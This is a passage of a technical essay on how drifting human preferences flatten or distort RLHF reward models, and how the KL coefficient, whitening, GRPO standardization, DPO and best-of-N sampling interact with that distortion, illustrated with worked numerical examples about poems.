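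Few language model developers freeze a reward and refit β, but methods that fit a shared reward with a separate β for each worker, such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, can produce the same result. Suppose one worker in a large crowd changes her mind as in comparison B while the others keep the early preference. Their answers keep the shared reward near its early value, so her β falls to about 0.40 of theirs and she looks unreliable. If everyone changes their mind together, the reward difference for comparison B falls to zero and nobody's β changes, so she looks indifferent instead.

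Too much freedom in the reward causes the opposite mistake. Hess and Rose point out that a model that lets each taste vary independently, without a shared scale, will overstate differences in taste when people actually differ in consistency. Such a model can represent a single change in consistency (β) only as many separate changes in taste.

### When answers meet more than one rival

Free rewards can match every frequency in the example because the two comparisons share no poem. If a poem appears in several comparisons, the model must use one score for it in all of them. Drift in one comparison can then distort another, even if the model can score each answer freely.

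*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The date is one of its examples. The paper proves that, in the limit of unlimited data and when developers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others.

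Suppose a rater makes no mistakes. For the first 60% of the project, she ranks a rhymed poem above a funny one and the funny one above a plain one. Then she turns against rhyme, and her order becomes funny, plain, rhymed. The rhymed poem wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 60%. The funny poem wins 40% against the rhymed one and 100% against the plain one, for an average of 70%. The fit therefore ranks the funny poem first because it always beat the plain one. It gives the funny poem a reward 0.31 higher than the rhymed poem's and predicts that the funny poem wins 58% of their direct comparisons, when it actually won 40%.

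*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this rule is harder to see in practice because real datasets contain only a sparse sample of the possible comparisons, and because the reward model has to generalize across prompts and answers, so it can't score every answer independently.

### Why a neural reward model falls in between

A neural reward model computes its scores from features that many answers share, which spreads the effect of drift. Suppose the model scores poems on two features, relevance and rhyme, with one weight for each. The rater's true weight for relevance stays at 2, while her weight for rhyme changes from 2 to −2. Comparison A tests relevance alone and comparison B tests rhyme alone. If both comparisons have the same number of labels, the fitted weights are 2 for relevance and 0 for rhyme, just as with free rewards.

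Suppose a third comparison, with as many labels as each of the others, has one poem that is both more relevant and better rhymed. Its true margin is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the rater picks that poem 74% of the time overall, which corresponds to a margin of 1.05. But weights of 2 for relevance and 0 for rhyme would predict a margin of 2. The model has only two weights to fit three frequencies, and the best fit gives relevance 1.57 and rhyme −0.21. Comparison A's margin falls 22%, from 2 to 1.57, because relevance and rhyme appear together in the third comparison. A model with enough features to fit all three frequencies would leave comparison A's margin at 2.

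In a large network the features are not named, but the same sharing takes place. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one comparison changes the score of some other answer. The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. If only the weights change, one training step on a pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$ by

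$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\big\rangle.$$

Here η is the step size, and $g$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the other answer's representation is more aligned with the chosen answer than with the rejected one.

In comparison B, labels from the first half raise the scores of neatly rhymed poems in general, and labels from the second half lower them. While the model still gives the neat poem a positive margin, the later labels cause larger steps, because $g$ is larger for choices the model gave a low probability. On balance, these labels therefore reduce the margin for comparison B and for every comparison that the network represents in a similar way. Labels for comparison A push its margin back up. How much A's margin shrinks depends on how similar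 the two representations are, how many labels each comparison has, and how long training continues.

The formula assumes that the representations stay fixed, but Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments and still saw the behaviour it predicts. In one experiment, they trained reward models to favour replies that agree with a given statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing replies, and then tested them on paraphrases. Ordinary reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly. Implicit reward models, which derive the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of an answer, ranked only about 2% correctly. A change in preferences should therefore spread readily to reworded answers in an ordinary reward model, but in an implicit one it could move their rewards in the wrong direction.

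Training on a narrow set of comparisons can shrink reward margins across many fields. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a finished reward model with eight billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the label favoured the politer one. They then tested the model on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight fields, including law, sport and personal finance. Before the extra training, the sound answer scored higher in every pair, by 37 points on average. Afterwards, the average lead was 3 points, and the harmful answer scored higher in 9.5% of pairs. The compression was nearly uniform, with the lead in each field shrinking to between 6% and 10% of its former size.

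Another run used reversed labels for medical advice, so the harmful answer counted as the better one. After training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the margins had already shrunk to about a quarter of their original size, but the sound answer still scored higher in 92% of all pairs.

Puri and Prakash measured spillover rather than drift. They trained a finished model on new labels instead of pooling old and new ones, and the politeness labels didn't contradict anything the model had learned about harm. They attribute the shrinkage to narrow fine-tuning itself. Their two base models came from one laboratory, and they ran most configurations only once. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a neural network will confine a change to the comparisons that caused it.

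Pooling labels that follow different standards also has drawbacks. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not consistently come close to the performance of models trained on only one kind. Those labels differed in objective rather than date, but in both cases a single score has to fit labels that follow different rules.

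### A calibrated β can miss the drift

The calibration task that Ghosal and colleagues used can't detect changes in people's own preferences, because it estimates β from an assigned reward without relying on those preferences.

Suppose the developers calibrate β by asking the goldfish rater to award one point per rhyme and pick the poem with more points. She has come to dislike rhyme by September, but she counts as carefully as she did in March, so the calibrated β is 1 both times, which correctly measures her care. When the developers then fit her own reward with β fixed at 1, they can match the 50% frequency in comparison B only by setting the reward difference to zero. The change in her preferences therefore shrinks the fitted reward difference instead of lowering β.

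Ghosal and colleagues' study with real people didn't test this case. Seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers estimated β from four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of a default of 1 improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult, and didn't worsen learning from comparisons. The researchers chose all five rewards, so the correct answers didn't depend on participants' own tastes.

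Even with fixed preferences, a β measured on one reward may not apply to another. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people an optimism bias, which made them overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The fitted β then varied considerably between rewards. For some strengths of the bias, the Boltzmann model did not describe the behaviour well under any reward. If a rater's new preference involves a bias that the old one didn't, a β calibrated on the old preference may be wrong for the new one.

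### The rater's state as a source of drift

A rater's preferences may also shift with the conditions of the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the rater's emotional and mental condition while labelling the rater state, $s$. They let the reward depend on it, and average the choice probability over the states that occur in the data:

$$\bar p(y\succ y')=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y\mid s)-r(y'\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

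This is the pooled average, taken over states instead of dates. Under the definitions used here, a state that changes which answer someone prefers causes drift, even if the state is temporary and the person would later disown the choice.

State effects that scatter evenly around a stable preference shrink the margin, as other symmetric drift does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a different result when one state persists and pushes choices the same way. In a simplified version of their model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which raises the probability of choosing $y$ from $p_0$ by $\delta$. The pooled probability is then

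$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta.$$

If 20% of labels come from the altered state, and that state raises the frequency of choosing one answer over the other by 15 percentage points, $f\delta$ is 0.03. For two equally good answers, the overall frequency then rises from 50% to 53% and the fitted reward margin from 0 to 0.12. State effects can thus create a reward difference between answers that raters have no stable preference between. The same three points change the margin more when the preference is already strong. Raising the frequency from 88% to 91% increases the margin by 0.32.

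Shared working conditions make the shift harder to measure but don't make it smaller. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers from raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels carry about as much statistical information as labels from 48 independent raters, but the expected shift is still $f\delta$. Agreement within a group is not evidence against a shift, because the whole group may have shifted together.

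The effect would also be uneven, because $\delta$ can differ between prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge and validate a user's feelings. This shift would matter for prompts about grief or loneliness but hardly at all for arithmetic.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the size of the effect or the correlation between raters in real preference data. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to such material, but this requires labelling records that companies keep private. Their proposed pilot study would examine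 only whether their measures of emotional style in model outputs are reliable.

### Four readings of one frequency

A fitted margin of zero, as in comparison B with free rewards, means only that people chose each poem half the time. The rater may have guessed or changed her mind halfway through. Two groups of raters with stable preferences may disagree, or the poems may be about equally good. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework, the date, the rater's identity and random error in judgement all count as hidden context.

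Researchers can sometimes measure preference stability and choice consistency by repeating a survey. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports high levels of both in a repeated survey about food technology. Consistency depended on the complexity of the choice and the respondent's cognitive capability, which fits the explanation that inconsistent choices were errors. However, people who agreed to take the second survey had been more consistent in the first, so the result probably overstates how stable and consistent the whole population is.

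The β of 0.40 from the fixed early reward is just as ambiguous. It could come from a rater with steady tastes who makes mistakes 31% of the time, or from a careful rater who changed her mind about rhyme. It would also be 0.40 if half the raters had always disliked neat rhymes, or if the true reward differences had been 0.8 and the early fit had overstated them. Frequencies for each comparison separate these four explanations into two pairs. A careless rater and an overstated reward both give 69% in each comparison, while drift and disagreement both give 88% in comparison A and 50% in B.

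## How a flattened reward interacts with the KL coefficient

When developers train an AI system against a reward model, the result depends on the reward divided by the KL coefficient τ. If pooling has shrunk every reward margin by the same factor, lowering τ by that factor fully compensates. But no value of τ can repair the result if pooling has shrunk some margins more than others or made a reversed preference look like indifference.

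Both statements are mathematics. Their practical importance depends on the training method, because several common methods rescale the reward before using it.

### The optimal policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. For a language model it is π, the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. For a single prompt, the training objective is the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that maximizes it is

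$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Solving this formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\tau\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

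The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a similarly short proof and notes that several fields discovered the result independently.

Comparing two answers removes $Z$. In the form that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*,

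$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\tau}.$$

Training adds the reward difference, divided by τ, to the reference model's log-odds. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Under this interpretation, a flattened reward is weaker evidence and changes the prior less.

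Suppose β is 1, as is usual for language models, so the reward difference equals the margin. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the KL coefficient τ is 1, the trained model gives the better answer exactly as often as raters chose it. At τ = 0.5 the log-odds double, so the model gives that answer more often than raters chose it.

If pooling multiplies all the rewards by a shrinkage factor $c$, the term added to the log-odds becomes $c\,(r_1-r_2)/\tau$. Dividing τ by $c$ instead would give the same term. Multiplying the rewards by 0.4 with τ = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as using accurate rewards with τ = 1.25.

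With τ = 0.5 and two equally likely answers, a margin of 2 adds 4 to the log-odds of the better answer, which raises its probability to 98.2% and gives a KL divergence of about 0.60. If the margin shrinks to 0.8, the better answer gets 83.2%, and the KL divergence is about 0.24. Milder drift has a much smaller effect. For the rater whose margin fell from 3 to 1, the fitted margin of 1.67 still gives the better answer 96.6%.

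For small changes, the distance the policy moves falls with the square of $c$. Write $\lambda=c/\tau$ and let $A(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the reference model's answers. Dymetman's identity gives the KL divergence of the optimal policy as $\lambda A'(\lambda)-A(\lambda)$. When λ is small, $A(\lambda)$ is approximately λ times the mean reward plus $\lambda^2/2$ times its variance. The mean cancels, leaving

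$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c^2}{2\tau^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r).$$

In the example, the KL divergence fell to 40% of its former value, whereas the $c^2$ approximation gives 16%. The approximation fails there because the changes are large, and the KL divergence for two equally likely answers can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. With τ = 10, the two margins give KL divergences of about 0.0050 and 0.0008, a ratio of 16%, as predicted.

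A flattened reward can also change which answer the model prefers, if the reference model leans the wrong way. Suppose the reference model favours the off-topic shark poem over the goldfish poem by 10 to 1. For two outcomes, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives a formula for the new probability in terms of the old one. In the notation here, with margin $m$, a starting probability $q$ becomes

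$$p=\frac{e^{m/\tau}q}{1-q+e^{m/\tau}q}.$$

At τ = 0.5, a margin of 2 raises the goldfish poem's probability from 9% to 85%. A margin of 0.8 raises it only to 33%, so the trained model would still usually write about sharks, even though the reward model ranks the two poems correctly. In general, Yang and colleagues show that the optimal policy still favours the worse answer whenever the reference model's log-odds for that answer over the better one exceed $m/\tau$.

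### Lowering τ to compensate

The obvious way to repair a flattened reward is to lower the KL coefficient τ, and comparisons A and B show when this works. The rater's preference for the goldfish poem in A never changed, while her preference for the neat poem in B reversed halfway through. The fit with one β gave both comparisons a margin of 0.8, while the fit with free rewards gave margins of 2 for A and 0 for B.

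The table gives the probability of each named poem under the optimal policy, assuming the reference model assigns equal probability to the two poems in each pair.

| | Her current preferences, τ = 0.5 | One β, τ = 0.5 | One β, τ = 0.2 | Free rewards, τ = 0.5 | Free rewards, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A: goldfish poem | 98.2% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Comparison B: neat poem | 1.8% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 50% | 50% |

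With a single β, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 exactly restores comparison A. But because it restores the strength of the rater's early preferences, it also raises the neat poem's probability from 83.2% to 98.2%, although she has since turned against that poem.

These numbers assume that the developers multiply the frozen reward by the fitted β before training on it. If they discard β and use the frozen reward directly, the two poems' scores still differ by 2 in both comparisons. Training then produces the policy in the τ = 0.2 column, although nobody has changed τ.

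With free rewards, the fitted margin in comparison B is zero and stays zero when divided by any τ, so the neat poem keeps its probability under the reference model. Lowering τ only strengthens the model's preference in comparison A, which was already correct.

Partial compression lies between these cases. In the earlier example with shared features, the fitted margins after a third comparison were 1.57 for relevance and −0.21 for rhyme. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.39 brings the goldfish poem back to 98.2%. The neat poem then gets 37%, which is correctly below 50% but still far above the 1.8% that her current taste would give.

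So τ can undo only uniform compression. Dividing every margin by the same positive number can't change the ratio between two margins, reverse a sign or turn a zero into a preference. Giving each prompt its own τ could change the ratios between prompts, but it still couldn't fix a reversed sign or a zero. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the coefficient for each training example, but it has the same two limits because every coefficient is still positive. To correct uneven compression this way, a team would also need to know how much each margin had shrunk, and the pooled labels don't show that.

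The same paper relies on an earlier result that lets developers approximate the effect of a different coefficient without retraining, by mixing the raw scores that the trained and reference models give to possible next words. Developers can therefore correct uniform compression after training. If $c$ is 0.4, they would multiply the trained model's departure from the reference model by 2.5. This correction is exact when applied to whole answers, where it turns log-odds of 1.6 into 4, but approximate when applied to scores word by word.

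Whether lowering τ is worth it depends on how many preferences reversed. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of prompts are like comparison B and the rest are like comparison A, with a single β for all of them. If the policy gives the early favourite a probability $p$ on every prompt, it produces the poem she currently prefers with an average probability of

$$(1-f)\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

This average rises with $p$ only if $f$ is below one half. When half the prompts have reversed, as in the table, it is 50% whatever τ is, because each gain in comparison A comes with an equal loss in comparison B.

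If her preference has reversed on only one prompt in ten, the fitted β is 0.84, and she gets the poem she currently prefers 87.3% of the time at τ = 0.5. Lowering τ to 0.42 to compensate raises this to 88.6%. A reward model that had learned her current preferences would give 98.2%. Most of the loss comes from ranking the poems in the wrong order on a tenth of the prompts rather than from the reduced scale.

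### How training methods change the scale

A team that keeps τ fixed, for example by copying it from an earlier project, passes the whole effect of compression on to the policy. If the team instead tunes τ for each reward model, by trying several values and asking people to judge the results, it will compensate for uniform compression without noticing.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) encounters a similar problem when it derives a reward from how far training moved another model. The size of that reward depends on the KL coefficient used to train that model, which can't be recovered afterwards, so no new coefficient chosen in advance will suit every case.

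The coefficients that developers use are often far below 0.5. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people rated OpenAI's InstructGPT highest with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 did badly. With a coefficient of 0.02, a margin of 0.8 adds 0.8/0.02 = 40 to the log-odds, which makes the better of two answers that started out equally likely practically certain, as does a margin of 2. At such coefficients, the optimal policies for the full and the shrunken reward would hardly differ on this pair, but training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum, so compression matters mainly because it affects how fast the policy moves.

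#### Controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted the coefficient after each update:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the relative gap between the actual and target KL divergence, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the policy has moved too little, τ falls by up to 2% per update.

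Such a controller cancels uniform compression. The optimal policy depends only on $c/\tau$, so a reward of the same shape gives the same policy at the same KL divergence. The controller would need at least 45 updates to compensate for a $c$ of 0.4. Adaptive controllers are still in use. *ClaHF* (2026) uses one to train text classifiers, and *Pixelis* (2026) keeps the KL divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 with a coefficient that can vary from 0.001 to 100.

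When pooling shrinks some reward margins more than others, a controller that holds average KL divergence at a target moves the model less on the comparisons where preferences drifted and more on the rest. Suppose the target is an average of 0.30 over comparisons A and B. If both margins are 2, the controller settles at a τ of about 1.07, and each favoured poem gets a probability of about 87%. If pooling has reduced the margin in comparison B to zero, the KL divergence there is also zero. The controller then lowers τ to about 0.5 to meet the target, which raises the goldfish poem's probability to 98%, so the rater's change of mind about rhyme makes the model more likely to stay on topic.

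If the target were 0.60, the controller could never reach it. Comparison A can contribute at most 0.69, so the average over the two comparisons can't exceed 0.35. τ would keep falling until it hit a floor or the run ended.

#### Whitening

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, subtract the mean from the reward model's scores and divide by their standard deviation before applying the KL penalty. If flattening compresses all the scores by the same factor, their standard deviation shrinks by that factor too, so the division undoes the compression.

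If the compression is uneven, this rescaling, called whitening, also inflates the stable margins. In a batch with one copy of each of the four poems and each pair's scores centred on zero, the scores before the drift are 1, −1, 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Free rewards fitted to the pooled labels are 1, −1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Whitening then raises the margin in comparison A from 2 to 2.83 and leaves the margin in comparison B at zero.

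*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents an optional step, taken from Ziegler and colleagues' code, that divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. If a team does this after subtracting the KL penalty, it rescales the reward and the penalty together, so the differences in reward stay just as small relative to the penalty.

#### Standardizing within each prompt

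Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's mean from each score. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

The division removes compression separately for each prompt, so it handles some cases that a single τ can't. But it also enlarges differences that should stay small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, only the sign of the reward difference remains. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out a case with eight answers, seven with equal rewards and one slightly higher. However small the difference, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same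 as if one answer were right and seven were wrong.

Reversed preferences are a likely source of tiny differences. Suppose slightly more of the labels for comparison B came from the first half of the project, so that the neat poem won 51% of the time. Its fitted margin is 0.04, which would ordinarily give it a probability of 52% at τ = 0.5. But standardization makes that margin count as much as the margin of 2 in comparison A.

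The KL penalty doesn't necessarily hold this back. For two answers that start out equally likely, let $p$ be the current probability of the higher-scoring one. In very large groups, the standardized reward pushes its log-odds up with a force of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, from which the margin has cancelled out. The penalty pulls back with a force of

$$\tau\,p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At τ = 0.5 the push is stronger than the pull at every $p$, so training moves towards certainty whether the margin is 2 or 0.04. They can balance only if τ is above about 1.5. If 51% of a rater's labels date from before she came to dislike neat rhymes, the model could therefore end up writing almost nothing else for her.

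*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested division by the standard deviation on open-ended writing, using the kind of reward model that developers fit to comparisons. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing benchmark, and from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following. The division made little difference when a program marked mathematical answers right or wrong. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when the scores are close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this by proving that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in the training signal is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance.

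Current methods differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between GRPO and two of its popular variants to how each treats the standard deviation. One variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also omits this step and uses no KL penalty. When teams use such recipes with a reward model, uneven compression carries over unchanged to the training signal.

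#### Resetting the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that such resets improved results on a summarization task (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The formula for the optimal policy implies that resetting has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by the number of rounds, provided that each round reaches its optimum. Each round adds another $m/\tau$ to the log-odds of the better answer, so two rounds with a margin of 0.8 and τ = 0.5 give that answer a probability of 96.1%. A team that resets the reference model until the outputs look good enough therefore compensates for compression without measuring it.

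#### Direct preference optimization and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It substitutes the formula for the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. For one comparison the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right]\right).$$

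When a pair has many labels, the loss is lowest where the quantity inside the outer brackets equals the log-odds of the labels. The model's own log-odds then change by the log-odds of the labels divided by τ. At τ = 0.5 this change is 4 for comparison A and zero for comparison B, the same as with free rewards. On rhyme, the model keeps the reference model's preference, if it had one.

With a single label per pair, the observed log-odds are infinite and there is no such minimum. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that the rewards implied by DPO tend to grow without limit. The amount of movement then depends on how much the pairs have in common and when training stops, and the formula is only a rough guide.

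In best-of-N sampling, developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so compressing them uniformly has no effect. If a worse answer scores highest, developers keep it even if the scores are almost equal.

### Whether a flatter reward prevents over-optimization

Training a policy against a reward model for too long can make its outputs worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimization. With τ fixed, a flattened reward keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so it might seem to offer some protection.

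The classic measurements support a limited version of this idea. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against these, and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning approximately followed

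$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the reward model. The gold score rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the run settle sooner, which they called "akin to early stopping", though they warned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. By this account, uniform compression with a fixed τ also amounts to early stopping, which helps a run that would have gone past the peak gold score but harms one that would have stopped before it.

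*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a way to choose the stopping point. It proves that the achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL divergence allowed should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule fitted well for reward models of several sizes and with noisy labels.

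Under this rule, the right distance depends on how informative the labels are. Labels that predate a change of mind are less informative about current preferences than the same number of newer labels, so a shorter distance may well be sensible. But compression shortens the distance by a factor of roughly $c^2$ regardless of the number of labels, so it would give the right distance only by luck. Aouad and colleagues also assume that all the labels come from one fixed reward.

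Staying close to the reference model doesn't protect against every kind of error either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a reward equal to true usefulness plus an error. If the error is independent of usefulness and both have light tails (extreme values are very rare), then relaxing the KL penalty enough makes the optimal policy as useful as desired, provided usefulness has no upper limit. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn enormous rewards without being more useful, even while staying very close to the reference model. Multiplying a heavy-tailed error by 0.4 leaves it heavy-tailed, so compression can't rule such policies out. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness. Errors from drift need not be, since they fall on the qualities people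 changed their minds about.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related argument that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In its experiments with a small language model, raising the coefficient kept the policy nearer to its starting point but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold score. When drift has distorted the reward, reducing all movement lowers the outdated neat poem from 98.2% to 83.2%, but it also lowers the goldfish poem, which the rater still wants.

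Ackermann and colleagues find that flatness is associated with accuracy, but by flatness they mean the absence of sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer causes a large jump in its score. They argue that a policy often exploits a reward model at these peaks. In their experiments, steering training away from them gave better results than a KL penalty. Uniform compression shrinks the peaks and the genuine differences by the same factor, so the peaks still stand out just as much.

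A flatter reward can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a language model is likely to produce, training must be slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The minimum training time scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so multiplying all rewards by 0.4, which cuts the variance to 16% of its original value, raises this minimum by a factor of about 1.8.

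The main experiment compared seven sources of reward for one language model. Five were reward models trained in the usual way on different data, one was the gold reward that stood in for people, and one was a version of the gold reward that ranked answers identically but gave them scores that were closer together. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The compressed version of the gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In longer runs, however, the gold score levelled off sooner with the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

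These results apply more to uneven compression than to uniform compression, because Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on the same scale. Without a KL penalty, uniform compression multiplies every step of plain gradient training by $c$, so a run with a $c$ of 0.4 takes 2.5 times as long. But language model developers mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size to the typical size of recent gradients. This is why Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to have no effect on their training. Such optimizers still can't restore the separation between two answers' rewards if pooling has shrunk it relative to the other separations.

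### Evidence for the whole path from drift to policy

No published study appears to trace preference drift from the labels, through a flattened reward model, to the trained system's behaviour. The algebra of pooling describes how drift flattens the reward model, and the formula for the optimal policy describes how a flattened reward changes the policy. Gao and colleagues and Razin and colleagues measured how reward models affect policies, but with underlying preferences that stayed fixed.

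*Controllable AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which standard DPO performs worse when preferences drift, and reports that a version that gives old labels less weight has a guaranteed limit on its losses. Since DPO has no separate reward model, these experiments can't show how much of the damage comes from smaller margins and how much from outdated ones. The paper also observes that a KL penalty "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward".

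*PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences reverse at once or gradually. In the gradual version, 75% of the users switch over the first three rounds of training and then keep their new preferences. Average reward fell sharply for every method during those rounds. By the tenth round, a method that explored more during the change was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one. The experiment measures how drift affects behaviour, but not through a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons.

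Gao and colleagues' design could fill the gap with one change. One gold model would label the first half of the comparisons, and a second, with partly different preferences, would label the rest. Researchers would then fit a single reward model to all the labels, train policies against it at several values of τ, and score each policy with the second gold model. If compression were the main problem, some lower value of τ would recover most of the loss. If the loss remained at every τ, the cause would be the outdated preferences themselves.

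## What drift does to the reward model's confidence estimates

"Confidence" in a reward model can mean at least four things: the predicted probability of a choice, the standard error of a fitted margin, the spread of a Bayesian posterior over possible rewards, or the disagreement within an ensemble of models. Drift makes labels contradict each other, which usually moves the predicted probability towards 50%. The other three measure uncertainty about a single fixed reward, and they can be very small even if no such reward ever existed, so small values don't rule out drift.

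Comparisons A and B show how this happens. The rater's margin for the goldfish poem in A stays at 2, while the margin for the neat poem in B falls from 2 to −2 halfway through. From here on, each comparison has 400 labels, half from each period. The figures for both comparisons are calculated from the Bradley-Terry model, not measured.

### Predicted probabilities

The fit with one β gives the goldfish poem a 69% chance of winning comparison A and the neat poem the same chance of winning comparison B. The estimate for A is underconfident, since the true figure is 88%, and the estimate for B is confidently wrong, since the rater now picks the neat poem only 12% of the time.

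With free rewards, the model predicts 88% and 50%. The right response to that 50% depends on its cause. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of a Van Gogh painting that viewers are equally likely to find peaceful or sad. If the viewers form two groups with opposite reactions, it helps to know who is looking, but if every viewer is torn, it helps to gather more evidence. For the goldfish rater, it would help to know the date.

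### Standard errors

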